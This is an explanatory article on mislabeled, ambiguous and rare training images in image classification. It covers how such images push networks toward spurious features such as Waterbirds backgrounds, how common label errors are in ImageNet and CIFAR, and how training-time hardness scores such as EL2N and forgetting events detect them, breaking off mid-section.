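# Mislabeled, ambiguous and hard training images: how they are detected and how they can push models toward spurious features

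## What are hard training examples and spurious features?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, healthy lung or pneumonia, waterbird or landbird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of example images, each labeled with a class. A hard example is a training image that a model fits late, unreliably or with a high error, whatever the reason. Its label may be wrong, it may resemble another class, people may disagree about it, or it may be a rare kind of picture.

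A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training images but does not determine whether the label is correct. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. The tokens have nothing to do with the lungs, and a model that relies on them can fail at a hospital with different tokens. Hard images can push a network toward spurious features because, when it cannot yet classify an image by its real content, it can still lower its error by using any cue that correlates with the label.

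### How a classifier learns

For each training image, the network outputs a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to one. A loss function turns this output into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is calculated from the recorded label even when that label is wrong. If a photograph of a gull is mislabeled "landbird", a network that correctly gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 and "landbird" 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6.

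Training lowers the average of these penalties. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write the quantity as

L(W) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W)),

where W stands for the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), N for the number of training images, f(xᵢ; W) for the output on image xᵢ, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. The computer draws a small batch of images, works out in which direction a change of the weights would raise the batch's loss fastest (the gradient), and takes a short step the opposite way:

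Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(Bₜ, Wₜ).

Here Bₜ is the batch, and the learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the images, and training usually takes many epochs. People call this procedure ordinary training, and its formal name is empirical risk minimization.

A kind of image that makes up 1% of the dataset gets 1% of the weight in the average loss, so a network can do badly on all such images and still have a low average. In a single training step, though, an image with a high loss usually changes the network's parameters more than one the network already classifies confidently. Hard examples therefore tend to have a disproportionate influence, especially late in training, when easy images contribute little.

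Developers lower the training loss to make the model accurate on new images. They estimate that accuracy with a test set, a collection of labeled images that they keep out of training.

### Memorization and simplicity bias

The test set is needed because a large network can fit almost any set of training labels. In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced a dataset's true labels with random ones and trained several standard networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on test images. Fitting individual labels without learning a rule that carries over to new images is called memorization.

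In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, once with true labels and once with random ones. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With random labels, the networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident while contradicting one another, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Memorizing random labels also took longer. Attri and Guth fitted curves across dataset sizes and estimate that, on a very large dataset, a network needs about 10 passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels and about 35 with random ones.

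So perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the labels are right. The slower fitting of random labels suggests that wrong labels might be detectable because networks learn them late. But a dataset of purely random labels doesn't represent a real one well, since a real one has a few arbitrary exceptions among many regular cases. For such mixtures, the order of learning matters most. Networks often learn simpler patterns before they fit noise, an observation for which Attri and Guth cite *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017).

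The general tendency is called simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes it as a network learning simple functions first and adding complexity only as far as the training data require. This is mostly helpful, since it would keep a network that could memorize everything from doing so right away, but it becomes a problem when the simplest pattern is the wrong one.

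*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examines how strongly networks can favor simple features over complex ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Although the network had ample capacity to learn the complex features, scrambling all 249 did not change its performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance.

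More training data can change which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A complicated rule takes more space to write down, so it is worth learning only if it saves more space than that in describing the data. The theory predicts that a network will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once there are enough images for the feature to save space overall, and their networks did this on a partly synthetic benchmark. The theory also implies that extra data can lead a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable.

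### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from one small dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from a collection of bird species and pasted each one onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

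The bird is the core feature, the part of the image that makes the label correct, and the background is the spurious feature. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) also distinguishes the two by frequency, with a core feature present in every image of its class and a spurious feature in only a fraction of them.

Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size. The last column below gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

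| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

The four counts come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). They agree with the dataset's original paper, which gives a total of 4,795 and names waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers against the groups in reverse order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group, but the original paper rules this out.

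Images in the first and last rows are bias-aligning, which means they have the background that usually appears with their class. The other 240 are bias-conflicting. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms by dividing how common a cue is within a class by how common it is in the whole dataset. A pairing of cue and class is bias-aligning if this ratio is above 1 and bias-conflicting if it is below 1. Water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and in 26% of all training images, so the ratio for waterbirds on water is about 3.7.

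### Why average accuracy misleads

A classifier that has learned nothing about birds would thus score 95%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero for this classifier. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each type of bird on land and half on water in the test set. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Without this weighting, the background-only classifier would average only 50%.

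Real networks show the same gap between the two measures. The first three rows below come from the 2019 paper that introduced the dataset. The fourth comes from a later run by other researchers, who did not apply the weighting to the test images.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 epochs (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped after 1 epoch (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.8% | 6.7% |
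| Strong penalty on large weights (Sagawa and colleagues) | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary (Roder and Schweighofer) | 93.6% | 74.9% |

Waterbirds on land carry so little weight that a 40% error rate on them lowers the weighted average by less than half a percentage point.

The second row shows that after one pass through the data, the network's scores are close to those of the imaginary classifier that sees only the background, as we would expect from simplicity bias. Fazla and Hashemi observed this process directly by feeding a network the bird and the background separately at intervals during training. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

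With 300 epochs, accuracy on the worst group of training images rises from 7.1% to 100%, but worst-group accuracy on test images reaches only 60.0%. Much of the late progress was therefore memorization. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A large network can reach zero training error by learning to recognize the birds themselves, or by using the background for the majority and memorizing the exceptions. If the majority is large enough and the background is the clearer signal, the second solution requires less memorization, and training tends to produce it. In their experiments, waterbirds on land had the highest test error of the four groups, although the large models classified every training image correctly.

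Such a network can still learn to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds, with the same 95% pairing, and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they showed the same network test birds on a plain grey background, the figure rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The original backgrounds had been overriding what the network had learned about the birds. This is compatible with the extreme results of 2020, which concerned what a network's predictions depend on, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues also examined what its internal features contain. Their finding weakened on artificial images in which the cue matched the label every time and the core feature was much harder to learn than the cue.

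### Hard examples inside Waterbirds

The dataset also contains errors. Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" because their species had similar names, and that some background scenes already contained birds, so a picture could show both classes. They corrected the labels and removed the pictures that showed both classes. Ordinary training then reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60% in the dataset's original paper.

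This comparison overstates the benefit of the correction, because the 60% came from a different team's training run. Ordinary training without these corrections has since given 73.8% and 74.9%, so the cleaning may account for only six or seven points. That is still a large gain from correcting so few labels, and the way the dataset was made suggests a reason. Backgrounds were usually matched to the labels, so most landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds would be placed on water, and in those images only the background matches the label. A network can fit such an image by memorizing it or by relying more on the background.

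One response is pruning, which means removing examples from the training set before the final training run. The downstream model is the classifier that the dataset is meant to train. To decide what to remove, researchers may study how a network behaves during training or use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network produces to represent an image, and similar images have embeddings that are close together.

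Removing all hard images would be a mistake. The 240 bias-conflicting images are hard for a network that has learned to use the background first, but they are also the only evidence in the training set that the background is unreliable. When Roder and Schweighofer trained without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird is also hard, but it teaches the network something false. Other hard images are correctly labeled but contain a spurious cue and a core feature that is difficult to make out. Mulchandani and Kim trace much of a network's reliance on spurious features to a small number of these images. All three kinds can have a high loss, so loss alone does not show which images teach a model something useful and which teach it the wrong cue.

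## What makes a training image hard, and how common is each cause?

Identifying why an image has a high loss requires knowing how well the label fits the image and how the image compares with the rest of the dataset.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) uses both relations to divide hard examples into three types, in order to test 13 methods for finding them. A mislabeled example has the wrong label. An outlier falls outside the range the dataset covers, such as a photograph of a cat among handwritten digits. The paper also counts badly pixelated or noisy pictures as "near" outliers. An atypical example is a real but rare member of its class, such as an object seen from an odd angle.

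Seedat and colleagues define types of hard examples using P(x), the probability of drawing picture x, and P(y | x), the probability that picture x has label y. Mislabeled examples differ from easy ones in P(y | x) but not in P(x), while outliers and atypical examples differ in P(x). An outlier has zero probability under the distribution that the other pictures come from, while an atypical example has a small positive probability. They suggest filtering out outliers, but keeping atypical examples and perhaps collecting more of them. The two are hard to tell apart in a finite dataset, since a picture that isn't similar to any of 5,000 others could be either.

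Two common kinds of hard image, look-alikes and ambiguous images, have no category of their own in this taxonomy. A look-alike, such as a husky that resembles a wolf, has the right label, and the dataset may contain hundreds like it, so it is neither mislabeled nor rare. The taxonomy accounts for look-alikes only indirectly, because resemblance makes some wrong labels more likely than others. An ambiguous image has two defensible labels, but the taxonomy assumes that every image has one true label, so it would class the image as correctly labeled or mislabeled depending on which label someone had chosen as the true one.

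| Cause | Is the recorded label right? | Is the picture unusual? | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | No | Not necessarily | Mislabeling |
| Resemblance to another class | Yes | Not necessarily | None |
| Ambiguity | It is one of several defensible labels | Not necessarily | None |
| Rarity | Yes | Yes, but it belongs | Atypical |
| No class fits | No label could be | Yes, and it does not belong | Outlier |

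The rows can overlap. A rare bird is easier to mislabel than a common one, and a picture that an ornithologist can label with effort may be ambiguous to non-experts.

### Three models of label noise

Researchers who study wrong labels usually make their own, by flipping correct labels according to a random rule. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, write such a rule as a set of probabilities,

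Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(recorded label is j | true label is i, picture is x).

The simplest rule is uniform noise. With K classes and a noise rate ε, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε, and each wrong class has the same chance:

Tᵢⱼ = ε / (K − 1) for every j other than i.

With ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, each of the nine wrong classes gets 2%, so a truck becomes a frog as often as it becomes a car. (Seedat and colleagues write the probability as 1/(K − 1), which is the chance of each wrong class once an error has happened.)

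Class-dependent noise allows some confusions to be more likely than others. Each pair of classes has a fixed mislabeling probability pᵢⱼ, so trucks can often be labeled as cars and almost never as frogs. These probabilities are the same for every truck, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. With image-dependent noise, the probability pᵢⱼ(x) also depends on the image x, so a blurred truck can have a 40% chance of being labeled "car" while a sharp one has almost none.

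The definition used by Seedat and colleagues requires mislabeled images to have the same distribution, P(x), as other images. Uniform noise meets this requirement because it mislabels a random sample of all images, but image-dependent noise concentrates errors on particular kinds of image, so P(x) differs between mislabeled and other examples. Wei and colleagues conclude from their data that human errors are image-dependent. Yet Seedat and colleagues found in their literature review that methods for finding hard examples have mostly been tested on uniform noise.

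### What a single label hides

All three models start from one true label per picture. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*, start instead from a distribution. Each picture x has a share sₖ for every class k, and the recorded label is one random draw from these shares:

P(y = k | x) = sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

The table shows three invented pictures, each labeled dog or wolf. The fourth column gives the expected number of people, out of 50, who would choose the recorded label. The last column gives the cross-entropy loss of an ideal model that outputs the true probabilities.

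| Picture | True probabilities (dog / wolf) | Recorded label | Expected votes for that label | Loss of an ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.98 / 0.02 | Dog | 49 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous animal | 0.55 / 0.45 | Dog | 27.5 of 50 | 0.60 |
| Clear dog, label flipped | 0.98 / 0.02 | Wolf | 1 of 50 | 3.91 |

An ordinary dataset contains only the third column. The first two pictures therefore have the same entry, although one label is almost certain and the other is little better than a coin toss. The ambiguous animal would get the other label 45% of the time, and its entry would then match that of the flipped dog. A few extra labels don't reliably reveal the ambiguity, because three people who label the animal independently will all agree 26% of the time.

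Careful workers can also produce flipped labels. If each clear dog has a 2% chance of being labeled a wolf, about 200 out of 10,000 will be. In a dataset of 900 clear dogs and 100 ambiguous animals like the one above, we would expect 18 "wolf" labels from the first group and 45 from the second. Changing all 63 to "dog" would correct 18 mistakes and overwrite 45 defensible labels.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

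The most thorough counts come from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Its validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has 50,000 pictures with one label each. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes relabeling all of them. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with image models suggesting candidates, and drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that stood out at first viewing. The resulting labels, called ReImageNet, divide the pictures as follows.

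| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, the original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, the original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect. Nearly a third of these errors are pictures that belong to no class, which Seedat and colleagues would classify as outliers. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gets a slightly lower rate, 11.1%, by leaving out the 2% of pictures on which an annotator was unsure. A further 30% of the pictures have a correct label but show several labeled objects. So only about 57% fit the textbook idea of one picture with one correct answer.

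*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced an earlier relabeling, *ReaL* ("reassessed labels"), which gives a different error rate. Guo calculates that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong when judged by the ReaL labels. Guo also compared the two relabelings picture by picture on the 48,912 pictures with a settled ReImageNet annotation.

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
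| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 (79.8%) | 4,448 (9.1%) |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 (4.9%) | 3,008 (6.1%) |

The two relabelings agree on 86% of pictures. But most labels are right under either standard, so two relabelings that picked out errors at random, at the same rates, would already agree on 77%. Of the labels that are wrong under at least one relabeling, fewer than a third are wrong under both.

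Much of the disagreement comes from differences in procedure. ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed, and for about 6% of pictures they accepted none. Guo counts the original label as wrong in those cases and names them as the main reason for ReaL's higher error rate. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes the same 6% as ambiguous pictures that ReaL left without a label. Without these pictures, ReaL's error rate is roughly 10%. ReImageNet's annotators instead started from the picture and drew boxes around whatever they noticed, so an original label that ReaL's procedure rejected could still be counted as correct.

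Class definitions explain some of the rest. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Whether a label is wrong depends on how one defines the class. Volkov and colleagues rewrote many definitions to match the pictures. They suggest their stricter definitions may exclude labels that earlier raters accepted, which would account for some of the 2,402 pictures in the lower left cell.

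I would not treat either relabeling as the truth. The 6% that both teams reject is the safest estimate of plain errors, and the 20% that at least one rejects is closer to an upper limit. This range is rough because both teams used suggestions from models and may share some mistakes. Trained annotators also miss things. When Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time.

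### Human disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

Labels from many people show how ambiguous an image is better than one more person's label does. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each. They chose this dataset partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, so people would often disagree. The 2,571 participants, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, first did a practice round. Every 20 trials they saw an obvious picture as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who did badly on these.

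In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, the most common vote differs from the recorded label for only 0.8% of pictures, or about 80, according to Guo. A lower rate is expected because CIFAR-10's ten classes don't overlap, unlike many of ImageNet's thousand.

The votes also show how sure people were. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, calculate that on average 95.4% of the votes for a CIFAR-10H picture agree with the majority. But among pictures with the recorded label "cat", the share of people who saw a cat ranges from 4% to 100%, and at the low end most people saw a dog, a frog or a deer. Although both are recorded as "cat", a picture at 4% probably has the wrong label, while one near 50% is ambiguous.

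Annotators disagree much more on other subjects. Schmarje and colleagues report average agreement of 93% for plankton, 72% for judgments of MRI scan quality, and 65% for pig photographs sorted into four classes. The MRI task has only two classes, so the majority always has at least half the votes, and 72% is weaker agreement than it seems. If such data had only one label per image, much of the ambiguity would go unnoticed.

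A split vote can still come from carelessness, and Schmarje and colleagues mostly use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because their data do not separate the two. Peterson and colleagues have some evidence that the votes reflect the pictures. They trained eight kinds of network to predict the full distribution of votes rather than one label. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less familiar pictures. The networks also became far less confident in their wrong answers. Random clicking is unlikely to have had that effect, but an average gain doesn't show that any particular split vote comes from ambiguity.

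### Rare pictures

No comparable percentage exists for rarity, because it depends on how unusual an image must be to count as rare. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, asked people to explain what made pictures atypical and sorted the answers into 20 reasons. These fall into four groups: unusual content (the largest), poor visibility of the object, poor image quality, and the way the photograph was taken. The team selected pictures that were likely to be atypical, so its counts show the relative frequency of the reasons but not how common atypical pictures are in an ordinary dataset.

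One narrow kind of hard image shows only a toy, drawing or other imitation of the object. In ReImageNet, these make up 410 of the 31,448 images with a single ImageNet class, or 1.3%. Every model that Volkov and colleagues tested was less accurate on them than on single-class images as a whole, and for one standard network the gap was almost ten percentage points.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also count an object as atypical if it appears in a setting more typical of another class. Waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset fit this definition, so a bias-conflicting image can be atypical even when the bird is an ordinary gull in plain view.

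### Error rates in training sets

All the error rates so far are for evaluation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes a relabeling of ImageNet's much larger training set by a neural network, which is no substitute for a human check. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training labels and warn that the training and validation images differ in content, so we can't assume that 11.1% of the training labels are also wrong.

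Wei and colleagues list error rates for several other training sets. They measured some of these rates by having Mechanical Turk workers relabel CIFAR's 50,000 training images.

| Labels | Classes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M, web images of clothes | 14 | about 38% |
| Food-101N, web images of food | 101 | about 20% |
| Animal-10N | 10 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per picture | 10 | about 18% |
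| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 10 | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker per picture | 100 | 40.2% |

The figures for Clothing1M and Food-101N are estimates from a checked portion of each dataset. The CIFAR rows instead measure how often the new workers' labels differed from the labels that come with CIFAR, which Wei and colleagues take as correct. These rows show the error rate a cheap labeling effort would produce, so the 18% figure does not mean that 18% of CIFAR-10's own training labels are wrong.

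Error rates depend heavily on how the labeling is run. Individual workers in CIFAR-10N were wrong about 18% of the time. In CIFAR-10H, which used the same marketplace and type of tiny picture, individuals disagreed with the majority less than 5% of the time. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues trained and checked their participants. Wei and colleagues wanted natural errors in CIFAR-10N, so they paid three cents for ten pictures, offered bonuses for volume, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. I think this difference in procedure probably explains most of the gap, although nobody has compared the two procedures on the same pictures.

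### Where wrong labels come from

Many errors in ImageNet began with a web search. People searched for a class name, and crowd workers then checked the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that this check could easily miss wrongly retrieved pictures because each worker saw only one proposed label, with no alternatives, and had to decide whether it was valid for the picture.

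Look-alike classes make this worse. One ImageNet picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved to look nearly identical. Volkov and colleagues discovered the error only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A crowd worker who is shown a horned desert snake and asked whether it is a horned viper will reasonably answer yes.

The same check produced labels that are correct but arbitrary. Workers were told to ignore any other objects in the picture, so the label usually named the object that had been searched for. A photograph of a desk is labeled "computer mouse", though it also shows a keyboard, a phone and several other objects that have their own classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* reports groups of duplicate pictures in which every copy has a different label.

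*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls these missing labels, to distinguish them from wrong ones. In its example from CIFAR-100, a picture labeled "forest" also clearly shows a man and a boy, which are both classes in the dataset. A network that answers "man" gets the same high loss as one that has misidentified what is in the picture. Estimates of how many ImageNet validation pictures have several valid labels range from about 15% in ReaL to 33% in ReImageNet. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites 30% from a hand-labeled sample of 1,000. The range is wide mainly because some teams searched the pictures more thoroughly than others.

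When workers choose from a full list of classes, they confuse classes that look alike. In CIFAR-100N, about 20% of snake and worm pictures have the other animal's label, and workers mix up beetles and cockroaches in the same way. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. Taking a majority vote among more workers corrects occasional slips but not mistakes that most people make.

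### Why human errors cluster

If two people mislabel the same picture, they often do so for the same reason, and that reason usually applies to similar pictures as well. The published figures for CIFAR-10N make it possible to check the first half of this. All three workers gave the same answer for 60.27% of the pictures, and all three were right for 59.79%. The difference, 0.48%, is about 240 pictures to which three people independently gave the same wrong label. If errors had been independent and uniform at the measured rates, we would expect three or four. (For some of the 240, the workers may have been right and CIFAR's own label wrong.)

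Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied the second half with a measure of memorization. For a picture xᵢ with recorded label yᵢ, it compares networks h that trained with the picture and networks that trained without it:

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with i) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without i).

Suppose a deer has the wrong label "horse". If networks predict "horse" 90% of the time when the picture is in the training set and 5% when it is not, the score is 0.85 and they have memorized the label. If the figures are 90% and 70%, the score is only 0.2. Those networks usually predict "horse" even without training on the picture, so they must have learned the mistake from other pictures.

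Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on one set of CIFAR-10N labels, each time leaving out a random 30% of the pictures under study. They repeated this with artificial class-dependent noise with the same overall rates of confusion between classes. Wrong human labels fell into the second situation, with both probabilities above 0.6, more often than artificial ones. The networks often failed to fit the artificial errors even when they were trained on those pictures.

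The team then located the learned errors among the embeddings of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Many formed tight groups inside their correct class, and the wrong label was usually that of the nearest other class. One group of deer was labeled "horse", and some airplanes were labeled "ship" or "bird". The deer look somewhat like moose, which have no class in CIFAR-10, so resemblance, rarity and perhaps the lack of a proper class all contributed to the same errors. Lim and colleagues judged the groups by eye on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and such maps can exaggerate clustering. The 240 shared mistakes are separate evidence that human errors concentrate on particular pictures, but not that those pictures resemble one another.

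A network can learn wrong labels more easily when they are clustered. An isolated error has correctly labeled neighbors, so the network can fit it only by treating that one image as an exception. In a cluster, the neighbors have the same wrong label, so a simple rule such as "animals like this are horses" fits them all, and the network can learn it early, like any other regular pattern. Lim and colleagues tested this effect by comparing artificial errors in tight clusters with artificial errors near a network's decision boundary, where it is least certain. With 35% of CIFAR-10's training labels wrong in both cases, the tested training methods were 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate when the errors were clustered, even though most of the methods were designed to cope with wrong labels.

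The mislabeled landbirds in Waterbirds are probably a natural example of the same thing. Because the mistakes followed species names, each would affect many similar birds, and a network could learn the wrong label from the type of bird as well as from the background.

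## How do scores computed during training find hard examples?

A hardness score ranks training images from easy to hard. To compute one, researchers usually train a network on the dataset and save its output for each image during training. Most scores start from pₜ, the probability that the network gives to the recorded label after epoch t. Some depend on how low this probability is, and others on how much it changes between epochs.

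Three invented pictures show the difference. The network has two classes, dog and wolf, and the last four columns give pₜ.

| Picture | Recorded label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | Dog | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ambiguous animal | Dog | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Mislabeled dog | Wolf | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The network's prediction matches the recorded label when the score is above 0.5. The score for the mislabeled picture of a dog stays far below 0.5 because the network has learned from other pictures what dogs look like.

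### Loss and EL2N

The simplest score is the loss, −ln pₜ. At epoch 2 it is 0.04 for the clear dog, 1.05 for the ambiguous animal and 3.22 for the mislabeled dog. The timing of the measurement matters because a large network eventually memorizes the wrong label, and the mislabeled dog's loss then falls to about that of the clear dog. An average over all epochs still reflects the high early values.

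Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced EL2N, which measures the distance between the network's output and the label:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖Pₜ(x) − y‖₂.

Pₜ(x) is the network's list of probabilities for all classes, y is a list with a 1 for the recorded label and a 0 for every other class, and E is an average over training runs. With the classes ordered (dog, wolf), the network's list for the mislabeled dog at epoch 2 is (0.96, 0.04) and the label's list is (0, 1). The difference is (0.96, −0.96), which has length 1.36. The maximum possible length is √2, about 1.41.

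With two classes, EL2N in a single run equals √2(1 − pₜ), so it ranks images exactly as the loss does. With more classes, the rankings can differ. If a network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 however the other 0.9 is divided. EL2N is 1.27 if all of it goes to one other class, but only 0.95 if nine other classes share it equally. For the same loss, EL2N is therefore higher when the network is confident in one other class than when it is unsure.

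A score from one epoch of one run can be misleading. The ambiguous animal has an EL2N of 0.92 at epoch 2 and 0.35 at epoch 3, so its rank depends on which epoch is used. Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten independent runs and found that scores from a single network worked less well. Some of the images with the highest averages had wrong labels, while others were unrepresentative of their class or had odd angles or unusual backgrounds.

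### Gradient norm

EL2N began as a shortcut for another score in the same paper, the gradient norm, or GraNd:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖₂.

This is the average length of the gradient of the image's loss with respect to the network's weights. A training step with learning rate η also changes the loss of any other image x*. To a first approximation, that change is the movement of the weights multiplied by the gradient of x*'s own loss. If we remove image xⱼ from the batch, the change in x*'s loss therefore shifts by at most

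η · ‖∇ℓ(x*, y*)‖ · ‖∇ℓ(xⱼ, yⱼ)‖.

Only the last factor depends on which image we remove, so ranking images by gradient length ranks them by the largest effect each could have on how the model learns the others. The actual effect can be smaller, because large gradients from different images can cancel out.

Paul and colleagues derived EL2N from GraNd by splitting the gradient into one part per class. Each part is the network's error on that class, Pₖ − yₖ, times the gradient of that class's raw output. If these output gradients are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the length of the full gradient is roughly proportional to the length of the vector of errors, which is EL2N. The approximation became accurate after a few epochs, and EL2N was better than GraNd for choosing which images to remove.

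Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd also worked before any training. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce this result and traced it to a bug in the software library Flax. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper, which now reports that scores from an untrained network perform poorly.

### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network misclassifies an image it had just classified correctly. If aₜ is 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 when it does not, a forgetting event is a step at which aₜ = 1 and aₜ₊₁ = 0. The predictions for the ambiguous animal go right, wrong, right, wrong, so it has two forgetting events. The clear dog has none. The mislabeled dog also has none, because the network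 never learned its label. To keep images that were never learned from ranking among the easiest, Toneva and colleagues treat them as forgotten infinitely often.

Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so each image is checked only when it appears in a batch. The count of times an image is forgotten is therefore a minimum. Across five runs on CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images were learned and never forgotten, compared with 91.7% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

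When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the images forgotten most often were ones with changed labels, and every image with a changed label was forgotten at least once. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels, so the changed labels caused the extra forgetting. The counts were also fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two runs and 0.98 between the totals of two sets of five runs.

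### Area under the margin

A forgetting event is all or nothing: a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01. The area under the margin, from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, keeps the size of the disagreement. It uses the network's logits, the raw outputs zₖ that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the largest other logit, and the score is its average over T epochs:

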